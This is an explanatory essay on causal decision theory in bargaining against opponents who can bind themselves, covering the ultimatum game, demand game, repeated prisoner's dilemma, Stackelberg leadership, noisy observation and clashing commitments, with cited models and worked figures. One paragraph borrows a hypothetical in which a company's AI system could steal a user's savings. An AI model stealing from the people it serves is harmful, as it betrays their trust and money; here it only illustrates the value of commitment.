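# How causal decision theory fares in bargaining against an opponent who can commit

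## What are causal decision theory, the ultimatum game and credible commitment?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice that tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s in response to puzzles about prediction, and the standard economic analysis of bargaining uses much the same rule. Following this rule can seem to put an agent at a disadvantage in bargaining, because the agent takes whatever its opponent has already fixed as given and makes the best of what remains. An opponent who visibly fixes its own behavior first may therefore leave the agent very little.

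Suppose two parties have $10 to divide. One of them, the proposer, names a split in whole dollars. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects it, and if it rejects, both get nothing. Before the offer, the responder has bound itself to reject anything below $9, and the proposer can see this. Any lower offer would bring the proposer nothing, so a proposer that follows CDT and wants only money offers $9 and keeps $1. Without the commitment, the textbook answer is the reverse, with $9 for the proposer and $1 for the responder. The figures come from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an online explainer by advocates of a rival theory. In that version the responder is simply predictable in its refusals, but a binding commitment leads to the same split.

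This proposer is a causal agent, meaning that it follows CDT, cares only about its own money and cannot commit itself. The last two traits are not part of CDT. The theory does not specify what an agent should prefer, so someone who hates unequal splits could reject an offer of $1 and still follow CDT.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

CDT and its main traditional rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), both rank acts by expected utility. To find it, one lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the utility of each by a probability, and adds up the products. The theories disagree about which probability to use. CDT uses the probability that the act would bring the outcome about:

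EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o)

Here a is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a □→ o) is the probability that o would happen if the agent did a. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which measures how likely o is once one learns that the agent has done a:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The first quantity measures how well the act serves the agent's goals, and the second measures how welcome the news of the act would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this contrast between efficacy and news value to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published it in 1978.

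For most acts the two probabilities agree. Studying raises the chance of passing an exam, so learning that someone has studied is evidence that they will pass. The probabilities differ when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. Suppose an infection made people fond of cats. Petting a healthy cat would then be evidence that the petter is infected, but it would not harm their health. CDT recommends petting the cat, while EDT, at least on a simple reading, may recommend against it.

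EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, EDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, so it recommends taking one. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already settled and taking both adds $1,000 whatever the probability that the million is there. Agents who take both mostly leave with $1,000, and critics have long held this against CDT. Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that it would be rational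 to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, while denying that it is rational to take one box when the time comes to choose.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of newer theories that includes functional decision theory. An LDT agent chooses the best output for its decision algorithm, taking into account every place where that algorithm is run or predicted. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and it need not accept an offer of $1 in the ultimatum game.

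### The ultimatum game

The opening case, without the binding step, is the ultimatum game. A side's disagreement payoff is what it gets if there is no deal, and the surplus is how much more the two sides get in total if they agree. If they are dividing $10 and both get nothing after a rejection, both disagreement payoffs are zero and the surplus is $10.

A sale price can obscure how the buyer and seller divide the surplus. In an example from Arbital, the only used car for sale in a town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer, so the surplus from a sale is $3,000. If the car sells for $5,300, the seller gains only $300, or one tenth of the surplus, because she gives up a car worth $5,000 to her.

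Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by backward induction. They work out what the last mover would do at every point it might reach, then what the earlier mover would do knowing this. The responder moves last. If it cares only about money, it accepts any offer of $1 or more, because accepting pays more than rejecting. If offered $0, it gets nothing either way. The proposer can predict that the responder would accept $1, so it has no reason to offer more.

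A responder offered $0 gets nothing either way, so accepting and refusing are both rational. Collins, in *Sequential games*, therefore finds two solutions when offers must be in whole dollars. In one, the proposer offers $1 to a responder who would refuse $0. In the other, the proposer offers $0 to a responder who would accept it. The familiar split of $9 and $1 is the first solution, and it also depends on the size of the smallest coin. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, shows that if money is perfectly divisible, the only solution is an offer of zero that the responder accepts. If the responder refused zero but accepted any positive offer, the proposer would have no best offer, because the proposer could always do better by halving a positive offer.

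CDT leads to the same choices. A responder offered $1 accepts, because accepting would cause it to have $1 and rejecting would cause it to have nothing. If the proposer correctly predicts this, offering $1 has the best consequences for it, so it makes that offer.

Backward induction also rules out some Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only its own. Suppose the responder's strategy is to reject anything below $9, and the proposer's is to offer $9. The proposer cannot gain by offering less, because the responder would refuse. The responder cannot gain by changing its strategy either, because it already gets $9 and never has to carry out a refusal. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though neither player has made a binding commitment, and a similar equilibrium exists for every other whole-dollar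 split.

However, the refusals would be foolish to carry out. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that rely on them. A subgame is a part of the game that begins at a single decision point and contains everything after it. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the subgame that follows an offer of $1, accepting brings $1 and rejecting brings nothing. A plan to reject is therefore not an equilibrium strategy there, so the $9 equilibrium is not subgame perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* cautions that the method predicts what happens only if the players all foresee that everyone will choose in this way.

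People often do not play this way. Osborne describes the first experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran with 42 economics students in Cologne. Proposers demanded 65 percent of the money on average, and 69 percent when the students played again a week later. Responders rejected almost a fifth of the offers. The students may have cared about fairness, or they may have carried over habits from daily life, where refusing a low offer earns a useful reputation. In either case they do not meet the definition of a causal agent, so the result is evidence about how well the model describes people and does not affect the derivation.

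### Commitment and credibility

The proposer gets $9 largely because the rules allow it only one offer, which it cannot revise, and do not allow the responder to make a counteroffer. In ordinary haggling, nobody has that protection unless they create it.

Haggling seems to have no natural stopping point, because both sides prefer any deal within some range to no deal, and each knows the other would retreat within that range if it had to. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by deliberately giving up the ability to retreat: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The idea also changed the direction of game theory. Myerson (2009), in *Learning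 from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build the modern theory, credited Schelling with first seeing how much depends on whether a player can commit.

A commitment is a step that removes or penalizes some of one's own later options. Schelling's example is a person buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, with $5,000 forfeited if he does. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. He no longer has to bluff that $16,000 is his limit, and the seller can take that price or keep the house.

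It is odd that giving up an option can help, because when you choose alone, you never lose by having an extra option you can ignore. But in a game, the other side's behavior depends on which options it thinks you will use, and the seller was counting on the buyer's freedom to pay $19,000.

The bet works only if the seller knows about it and believes in it. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to believe it will be carried out, which requires, among other things, that the other side can observe it. Schelling called an invisible commitment a needless surrender of flexibility. The standard example is from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically retaliate against any nuclear attack but keeps it secret, so it deters no one.

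The credibility a commitment needs to sway a causal agent can be calculated, and it rises with the size of the demand. Suppose a causal proposer assigns probability p to the responder being bound to refuse anything under $9, and expects it to accept $1 otherwise. Offering $9 leaves the proposer with $1, while offering $1 leaves it with $9 with probability 1 − p. Conceding is better only if 9(1 − p) is less than 1, which requires p to be above 8/9, or about 89 percent. If the demand were for $5, the threshold would be 4/9.

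A bare threat does not change the incentives of the agent making it. If a responder merely announces that it will reject anything below $9, it still prefers $1 to nothing when offered $1, and a proposer who knows this will ignore the announcement. The responder can change its incentives by signing a contract under which it forfeits $10 to a third party if it accepts less than $9. Accepting $8 would then leave it $2 worse off than refusing. Backward induction, which gave the responder $1 without the contract, now gives it $9, and the responder may itself be following CDT.

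Schelling compared the effect to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance," which asks which party to an accident was last able to prevent it. A committed bargainer hands that last chance to the opponent. If one driver is going too fast to stop, and the other driver knows it, the other driver has to give way. Stubbornness can deter an opponent from making a commitment, but stubbornness after the commitment is made only brings about the outcome both sides wanted to avoid.

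Real commitments are rarely this simple. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would put the bargaining back where it started. The seller might also have bound himself to $19,000 first. If the two communicate by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling remarked that there is no simple, universal way to make a commitment, and that who can do so, and how, depends mostly on institutions. Later theorists have built this difficulty into their models. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) derives the power to commit from the cost of conceding, so that it depends on what each player has demanded.

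### Three meanings of "exploited"

"Exploited" is a natural description of the proposer who keeps $1, but it can mean at least three things. Arguments about CDT that switch between these meanings go wrong.

Saying that an agent fares badly may mean only that it gets a small share of the surplus. This is true of the proposer facing the committed responder and of the responder who accepts $1 in the plain ultimatum game. A small share is weak evidence of a bad choice, because it can result from the agent's role. In the plain game the proposer gets $9, and two causal agents who swapped roles would also swap shares.

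Or it may mean that the agent gets less than another policy would have got in the same position. Whether this is true of the opening case depends on why the responder bound itself, which the case doesn't specify. If it would have done so against any proposer, no policy could have earned the proposer more than $1. If it did so because it foresaw that this proposer would give in, a proposer known to refuse anything worse than an even split might have met no commitment and kept $5 or more. In the same way, people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem do worse than people who take only one. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) cautions that no decision theory can earn the most in every situation, because one can always describe a situation that pays agents simply for using a different theory.

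The most serious charge against causal decision theory is that an agent following it will pay for a deal that leaves it worse off than walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed a sale in which this happens. A causal buyer pays $1 for a box that has a 25 percent chance of containing $3 and is otherwise empty. It loses 25 cents on average, although it could decline and lose nothing. The proposer in the opening case, by contrast, gets $1 and would have got nothing by refusing to deal.

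Blackmail can look like a loss of this kind. Arbital describes an enemy who sets up a mechanism that will automatically publish a damaging secret unless the victim pays 10 bitcoins. A causal agent pays, and is poorer than before the threat. But once the mechanism is running, refusing would leave the agent worse off than paying, so it has not passed up a way to avoid the loss. If the enemy would not have threatened a victim known never to pay, the causal agent has done worse than it would have with a policy of never paying.

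## How much does a causal decision theorist lose to an opponent who can commit?

In a simple bargain, a causal agent can lose almost everything it would have gained from a deal if its opponent can commit to a demand. The demand cannot leave the agent with less than its disagreement payoff, because the agent would refuse it. How much the agent loses depends on what it would have received without the commitment, which varies considerably between games.

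### Four cases

A causal responder in the ultimatum game loses nothing if the proposer can commit. It gets $1 either way, because the rules already hold the proposer to a single offer. Committing may even hurt the proposer if the responder can commit too. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, analyze a game in which both sides may bind themselves before the offer. A proposer who waits can adjust its offer to the responder's demand, but one who has already committed to a large share may be unable to meet that demand.

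A causal proposer is in a much worse position. Against a responder bound to refuse anything below $9, it keeps $1 instead of $9, so the commitment costs it $8. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes how such a proposer might come to offer $9 when it can predict the responder exactly. It checks every offer from $1 to $9, finds that the responder would accept only $9, and offers that. An EDT proposer does the same. The used-car example works the same way if a causal buyer names the only price. An ordinary seller who cares only about money would take $5,001, which leaves the buyer a gain of $2,999. A seller who has visibly bound herself to refuse anything below $7,999 gets that price, and the buyer gains $1.

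In the demand game, both players have the same role. Each names a whole number of dollars at the same time, and each gets its demand if the two add up to $10 or less. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the causal agent knows that its opponent has bound itself to demand $9. The agent demands $1, since it would get nothing if it demanded more. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, an online post about this game, replaces the committed opponent with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. The rock gets $9 because the other player cannot change its demand. Without a commitment, game theory does not determine the split, because every pair of demands that adds up to exactly $10 is a Nash equilibrium. If the two would otherwise have split the money evenly, the commitment costs the causal agent $4.

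The last case is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. In Arbital's version, each gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players do not know which round will be the last.

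Now suppose one player visibly commits to a policy. It will cooperate in two rounds out of three as long as the other player always cooperates, but if the other player ever defects, it will defect from then on. A causal agent that plays along gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 every three rounds. If the agent refuses, both players defect and it gets 3, so it plays along. The committed player then gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. If both had always cooperated, each would have got 6.

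This comparison assumes the game will probably last a while. Suppose the bound player defects in every third round, and each round has the same chance of being followed by another. The causal agent is most tempted to defect just before one of the bound player's defections, when it could take 3 at once and avoid getting 0 in the next round. It keeps cooperating only if the chance of another round is at least about 83 percent. A known last round matters less against a bound opponent than between two causal agents. Two causal agents who know when the game will end defect throughout, by backward induction from the last round, but a bound opponent does not reason this way. If the known last round is one in which the bound player was going to defect anyway, the causal agent still cooperates until only two rounds are left.

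| Game | Causal agent gets without the commitment | Causal agent gets with it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, as responder | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Ultimatum game, as proposer | $9 | $1 | $8 |
| Demand game | $5, if they split evenly | $1 | $4 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, per three rounds | 6, if both always cooperate | 4 | 2 |

The losses in the bottom two rows depend on the outcome one expects without the commitment. If the players in the prisoner's dilemma would otherwise have defected throughout, the commitment raises the causal agent's payoff from 3 to 4.

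### The general result

Let S be the sum to divide, d the causal agent's disagreement payoff and u the smallest unit of money. If the opponent has bound itself to a demand of x, the causal agent gets S − x by conceding and d by refusing. Its choice has no effect on the commitment, which is already in place, so CDT compares only these two amounts. The agent concedes if S − x is greater than d. The largest demand that meets this condition is

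x = S − d − u

and the causal agent is left with d + u. In the ultimatum game, S is $10, d is zero and u is $1, so the committed side gets $9.

Chlaß and Miettinen derive the same result for a sum of 12 euros and a proposer who gets 2 euros if there is no deal. They assume that an indifferent player agrees to the deal, so the responder doesn't have to leave the proposer an extra smallest unit. A responder who can commit therefore demands 12 − 2 = 10 euros, and the proposer gets 2 euros, the same as with no deal.

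The agent's loss is what it would have got without the commitment, minus d + u. The loss is greatest for an agent that would otherwise have held the stronger position, like the proposer in the ultimatum game. That agent would have left its opponent only one unit more than the opponent's disagreement payoff, so it loses the surplus minus two units, or $8 when the surplus is $10 and the unit is $1.

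A good alternative is therefore worth a lot to a causal agent. Suppose the car buyer could buy an equally good car in the next town for $6,000. Walking away would now gain him $2,000, so the committed seller could charge him at most $5,999.

The total payoff varies in the prisoner's dilemma, but the committed player still looks for the harshest policy that the causal agent prefers to refusing. Cooperating in two rounds out of three is the harshest such policy that repeats every three rounds, since cooperating in only one would leave the causal agent with 2, less than the 3 it gets by refusing. A longer cycle allows finer adjustments. If the committed player cooperates in 51 rounds out of 100, the causal agent gets 102 for playing along and 100 for refusing, so it plays along, and the committed player gets 249. The length of the cycle has the same role as the size of the smallest coin in the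 ultimatum game.

The result takes the disagreement payoff d as given, but an opponent who can also commit to doing harm can lower it. Arbital describes a "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma," in which either player can choose a third option that costs both of them $100. A player who visibly commits to that option unless the other cooperates can defect and still expect a causal agent to cooperate. The causal agent then gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The formula still applies, but d is now what the agent gets if the opponent carries out the threat.

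### Stackelberg leadership

Economists had studied this kind of advantage before Schelling wrote about bargaining. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market with two firms, in which the leader fixes its output first and the follower sees that output and chooses its best reply. The leader can predict the follower's reply to each output, so it picks the output that will be most profitable given that reply. When a bargainer commits against a causal agent, the bargainer is in the leader's position and the agent is in the follower's.

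Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, use a small game with this structure. The leader chooses a large or a moderate output, and the follower chooses a small or a moderate one. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

| | Follower: small | Follower: moderate |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: large** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader: moderate** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

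If the firms choose at the same time, the leader prefers the moderate output whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also chooses the moderate output, so the leader gets 3.20 and the follower 4.80. If the leader moves first and the follower can see its choice, the leader chooses the large output, and the follower's best reply is the small one. The leader's payoff rises to 4.80, and the follower's falls by half to 2.40.

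A follower can be worse off because it can see the leader's move. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), one player can learn the other's choice by simulating it, and always makes the best reply. When simulation is free or slightly subsidized, the simulated player can act as a Stackelberg leader, and the simulator gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 2 it would get if it could not simulate.

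A causal agent can also gain from its opponent's ability to commit. In another of their examples, Alice can hand her savings to a company's AI system, which could either earn $25,000 each for her and the company or steal the money. She expects theft, so she keeps her savings in the bank and neither side gains. If the company could visibly commit to honesty, Alice would hand over the money and both would be $25,000 better off. An opponent's commitment hurts a causal agent when the two are mainly dividing a fixed sum, as in the ultimatum game, but it can help both when distrust would otherwise keep them from creating a gain.

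### Imperfect credibility

So far the causal agent has been certain that the commitment will hold. When it has doubts, the earlier calculation for demands of $9 and $5 extends to a demand of any size. Let x be the responder's demand in dollars, and c the probability that the commitment will hold. The proposer can concede and keep 10 − x, or offer $1 and get $9 with probability 1 − c. There is no point in offering anything in between, because a bound responder would refuse it and an unbound one would have taken $1. The proposer concedes if

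10 − x > 9(1 − c), which means that x < 1 + 9c.

When c is one half, the limit is $5.50, so in whole dollars the responder can get at most $5. It can get at most $3 when c is one quarter and $7 when c is three quarters.

A responder loses money by asking for too much. With c at one half, if the responder demands $6, the proposer offers $1. The responder then gets $1 half the time and nothing otherwise, when it could have had $5 for certain by asking for $5. A causal proposer is therefore well protected against commitments it has good reason to doubt.

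That protection comes partly from the rules of the ultimatum game, which give the proposer the only offer. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies haggling between a buyer and a seller, neither of whom has that advantage. Its example is the Greek debt negotiation of 2015. In May the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, declared that his government would not back down on pensions and labor law, but in July he signed an agreement that broke almost all of his announced "red lines". Most observers had doubted that Greece would stick to them, which raises the question of why he bothered to draw them.

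In Tatur's model, each side names a price and may try to commit to it, but the attempt is unlikely to succeed, and the other side cannot see whether it did. If the prices conflict, a side that is not bound can insist on its price or compromise, and two sides that both compromise settle on a price in between. Even as the probabilities of success shrink toward zero, the split depends on their ratio. Two equally skilled hagglers who care only about money split the surplus evenly if their attempts are equally likely to succeed, but the seller gets three quarters of it if the seller's attempts are three times as likely to succeed as the buyer's.

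This is bad for an agent that cannot commit at all. In the ultimatum game, a responder whose commitment has a 5 percent chance of holding gets only the usual $1. But in the kind of haggling Tatur studies, an agent gets almost none of the surplus if its attempts to commit are far less likely to succeed than its opponent's, even when the opponent's commitments are also very weak.

### Private outside options

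The committed opponent also needs to know the largest demand it can safely make. In the general result, this depends on d, the causal agent's disagreement payoff, which the opponent may not know.

Suppose a causal responder has an outside option, such as an offer from someone else, and the proposer knows only that it is worth between $0 and $10, with every value equally likely. The responder accepts an offer of y dollars if its outside option is worth less than y, which has a probability of y/10. The proposer gets nothing after a refusal, so its expected payoff is

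(10 − y) × y/10.

The proposer's average payoff is highest, at $2.50, when the offer y is $5. An offer of $4 or $6 would bring $2.40 on average, and the usual offer of $1 would bring only 90 cents. Even a responder with no outside option gets $5, because the proposer cannot tell it apart from a responder with a good one. If a responder who can commit instead faces a causal proposer with the same kind of private outside option, the best demand is also $5.

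This protection depends on how uncertain the proposer is about the responder's outside option. If the proposer knew that the option was worth at most $2, it would offer $2 and keep $8. The uncertainty also wastes money, because a deal is worthwhile whenever the outside option is below $10, but the responder refuses the $5 offer half the time. If they always made a deal, the two would together gain an average of $5 over having no deal. With the $5 offer, the proposer gains $2.50 on average, the responder gains $1.25, and they lose the other $1.25 to refusals.

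The proposer's power to commit now matters, although it added nothing in the plain ultimatum game. After a refusal, the proposer would like to make a better offer, since the refusal shows that the responder's outside option is worth more than $5. A responder who foresaw this might turn down the first offer to get the second. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2023) notes that the standard theory predicts disagreement will not last long if a proposer can quickly change a rejected demand. To keep the offer at $5, the proposer needs either a rule against second offers or a commitment not to make one.

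### Noisy observation

Schelling insisted that the other side must be able to see a commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the other side sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

Suppose the follower in the two-firm example gets a report of the leader's output that is right 99 percent of the time. If the leader always chose the large output, the follower would be sure of this in advance. It would dismiss any report of a moderate output as an error and choose the small output regardless. But then the leader could switch to the moderate output without changing the follower's behavior and earn 6.40 instead of 4.80, so this is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomizes, both choose the moderate output, as they would if they chose at the same time. The follower ignores the report, and the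 leader gains nothing from moving first.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomized strategies. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in randomized strategies, and its outcome is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the two-firm game, the leader chooses the large output 99 percent of the time. The follower chooses the small output whenever the report is "large," and about 49 percent of the time when it is "moderate." Since the leader sometimes does choose the moderate output, a report of "moderate" may be correct, so the follower has a reason to pay attention to it. The leader earns 4.78 on average, just short of the 4.80 it would earn if the follower could observe its choice perfectly.

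Both equilibria exist, so the dispute is about which one to expect. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compares several processes by which players might reach an equilibrium through learning or imitation. Most of these processes can end in the outcome without commitment, and in typical cases that is the only long-run result, even when there is very little noise.

The students in Huck and Müller's experiment did the opposite. Twenty pairs played five rounds, with new partners each time and reports that were 99 percent reliable. Twelve pairs reached the Stackelberg outcome in the first round and 18 in the last. When the reports were only 90 percent reliable, the number rose from six to 12. The followers mostly believed the reports. Across all sessions with noise, they answered a report of "large" with the moderate output in only 16 of 212 cases, and the leaders learned to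 rely on this.

According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing the leader's move does the same damage as noise. If the follower bears such a cost, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it could not observe the move. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy, there is a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

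Bagwell's argument is also weaker in the ultimatum game than in the market with two firms. Suppose a causal proposer is certain that the responder has committed to refusing less than $9, and so offers $9 whatever the report says. The responder then has no reason to give up its commitment, because it gets $9 either way. The $9 outcome is therefore still an equilibrium when observation is noisy. So is every other whole-dollar split that gives both sides something, and the argument does not determine which one will occur.

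A causal agent may concede even if it isn't certain that its opponent has committed, because under CDT it acts on its probabilities, and it updates these on noisy reports. Suppose a proposer gets a report, 99 percent reliable either way, that the responder has bound itself to refuse less than $9. The proposer will concede if its probability that the commitment is real is now above 8/9. By Bayes' rule, this requires a prior probability of at least about 7.5 percent. If the report is only 90 percent reliable, the prior must be at least about 47 percent. Slight noise therefore does little to protect a causal agent that already suspected its opponent might commit.

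In Wolitzky's model, noise hurts the side making the demand without helping the other side. The claimant demands some share of a sum, possibly more than the whole. The responder sees the demand only roughly, then accepts or rejects it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Except in equilibria where the responder always refuses, the claimant demands exactly the whole sum. The responder would get nothing either way, so it is willing to accept, but it must refuse when the demand looks too large. If it always accepted, the claimant would demand even more.

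The refusals become more common as the noise grows. When the error in what the responder sees has a standard deviation as large as the sum, the two sides agree only 38 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent when it is half that large. The claimant bears the whole loss from these failures, because the responder's expected payoff is zero at every noise level.

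## What happens if the causal decision theorist can commit too?

CDT recommends that an agent bind itself whenever doing so would cause the other side to improve its offer by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of committing. A causal agent that can commit is therefore much harder to exploit than one that cannot, provided it commits in time. But when both sides can commit, they may bind themselves to incompatible demands.

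### When CDT recommends committing

A causal responder in the $10 ultimatum game can raise its payoff from $1 to $9 by signing an enforceable contract to refuse anything less than $9, provided the proposer sees the contract before making an offer. CDT therefore recommends signing if the fee is below $8.

Someone outside the game has to enforce the penalty. The online post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* points out that a responder could vow to throw its money away if it accepted a low offer, but it would have no reason to do so once it had the money.

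The proposer can use the same device. If it visibly binds itself to offer only $1 before the responder acts, it keeps $9, because a responder that then bound itself to refuse $1 would get nothing. Whichever side binds itself first gets $9, and it can do so while following CDT throughout.

The proposer has to commit first, though. In the game that Chlaß and Miettinen analyze, a proposer that commits at the same time as the responder gains nothing, because its commitment comes too late to influence the responder's demand.

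A causal decision theorist values a commitment only for what it would cause, and a commitment made now cannot change what the other side has already done. If the responder has already committed to accepting no less than $9, a causal proposer who then commits to offering no more than $5 will get nothing instead of $1.

The timing of a commitment also matters when the responder acts on a prediction. Suppose that on Monday the responder examines the proposer and predicts whether it would give in to a hard demand. If so, the responder commits to demanding $9. Otherwise, it makes no commitment. On Sunday, CDT recommends that the proposer bind itself never to offer more than $5, because this would change what the responder finds. The responder would then make no commitment, and the proposer could offer $1 and keep $9. On Tuesday, if the responder is already committed to $9, the same commitment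 would lose the proposer the $1 it could still get, so CDT recommends against it.

### Has an agent that commits abandoned CDT?

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argued that a rival theory doesn't deserve the credit when a causal agent does well only by binding itself to act as that theory recommends. If a policy is worth adopting in advance, a causal agent can commit to it then, and by CDT's own standard it should. A commenter called "interstice" objected that an agent that does this is behaving like an LDT agent, so its success supports LDT.

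The two argued about a case known as counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Interstice pointed out that a causal agent would commit to paying if it saw the case coming. Even if it didn't foresee that particular case, it would have a reason to commit to paying in cases of this kind. Without either commitment, it would expect to end up with less than an LDT agent.

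DiGiovanni replied that the interesting case is when the agent never had the chance to commit and is asked for $100 after the coin has landed. A causal agent then keeps its money, because paying would cause only a loss, while an LDT agent pays. So the two still behave differently when a commitment could no longer influence anyone. In DiGiovanni's bargaining example, an agent expects to do better with an aggressive demand, and its counterparts will make their own commitments before they can observe the agent's. The agent therefore has no causal reason to commit to a fair demand.

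DiGiovanni also compared the causal agent to a consequentialist who follows strict moral rules because doing so has the best consequences. The agent does not violate CDT when it later carries out its commitment, because the commitment has removed its other options.

Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought it would be fair to say that CDT was losing the competition if causal agents often turned themselves into LDT agents. Leong granted that, strictly speaking, the result would be "son-of-CDT", the kind of agent a causal agent would choose to become, but called the difference a technicality.

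How much the difference matters depends on when the agent can commit. If it could bind itself to a policy covering every later bargain before anyone had formed a view of it, its behavior would be hard to tell from an LDT agent's. If it first thought about committing after its opponent had studied it, the difference could amount to most of the surplus. In both cases the agent chooses commitments for their causal consequences, so it has not given up CDT, as DiGiovanni points out. But it does need the commitments, as interstice points out, because an agent that applied CDT afresh at each decision would not get the same results.

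Interstice also objected that if causal agents can simply commit to good policies, the bargaining failures DiGiovanni warns about elsewhere in the essay should not arise. DiGiovanni answered that an agent's commitment does not ensure that its counterpart will make a compatible one, whatever theory either follows.

### When both sides commit at once

Suppose two causal agents have $10 to divide. Before they talk, each can bind itself to demand $9, without seeing whether the other has done so. If only one commits, it gets $9 and the other takes the remaining $1. If neither does, they split the money evenly. If both do, there is no deal.

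| | Second agent commits | Second agent stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent commits** | $0, $0 | $9, $1 |
| **First agent stays flexible** | $1, $9 | $5, $5 |

Game theorists call a game with this structure Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other stays flexible. Neither wastes anything, but the agents can't tell from the game alone which of them should commit.

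There is also an equilibrium in which both agents behave alike, each committing with the same probability p. An agent is willing to randomize only if both options pay the same on average. Committing pays $9 if the other stays flexible, which is 9(1 − p) on average. Staying flexible pays $1 if the other commits and $5 if it doesn't, which is p + 5(1 − p). Setting the two equal gives

9 − 9p = 5 − 4p, so p = 0.8.

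There is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent chance that both agents commit and get nothing. Each agent's expected payoff is $9 × 0.2 = $1.80. If neither could commit, each would get $5.

A participant in a 2009 online discussion of decision theory suggested that two selfish causal agents who can both precommit will generally end up sabotaging each other. This happens in the symmetric equilibrium, where the power to commit costs the pair an average of $6.40 of their $10, but not in the other two equilibria, so "generally" is too strong for this game. If the agents can settle who commits, for example by a convention or a visible head start, together they still get the full $10, although one of them gets only $1.

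The amount they waste also depends on how much they can demand. If the only demand they can commit to is x dollars, where x is between 5 and 10, the same calculation shows that each agent commits with probability (x − 5)/5 and receives x(10 − x)/5 dollars on average.

| Demand | Chance that each commits | Chance of impasse | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 20% | 4% | $4.80 |
| $7 | 40% | 16% | $4.20 |
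| $8 | 60% | 36% | $3.20 |
| $9 | 80% | 64% | $1.80 |

A larger demand makes committing more tempting and leaves less for an agent that stays flexible, so agents have less reason not to commit.

A causal agent in this game has no reason to commit to $5, even though if both agents did, they would split the money and neither could gain by changing its choice. An agent that commits to $5 does no better than one that stays flexible if the other agent is flexible or has also committed to $5. If the other agent has committed to $9, the agent that commits to $5 does worse, because it gets nothing instead of $1. The usual reason for insisting on an even split is to deter larger demands, but a commitment that the other agent can't see in time won't deter it.

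These equilibria assume that each agent accurately estimates how likely the other is to commit. A causal agent commits to $9 whenever it puts that chance below 80 percent. Without the assumption of accuracy, two agents who each put the chance at 90 percent will both stay flexible and split the money evenly. If each puts it at one half, both will commit, and the certain impasse leaves them worse off than in the symmetric equilibrium because they underestimated each other's aggressiveness.

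### What the economic models find

Schelling raised the risk of clashing commitments in 1956, and economists have built formal models of it since the 1980s. In some of these models the power to commit leads to impasse and in others it doesn't, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about backing down.

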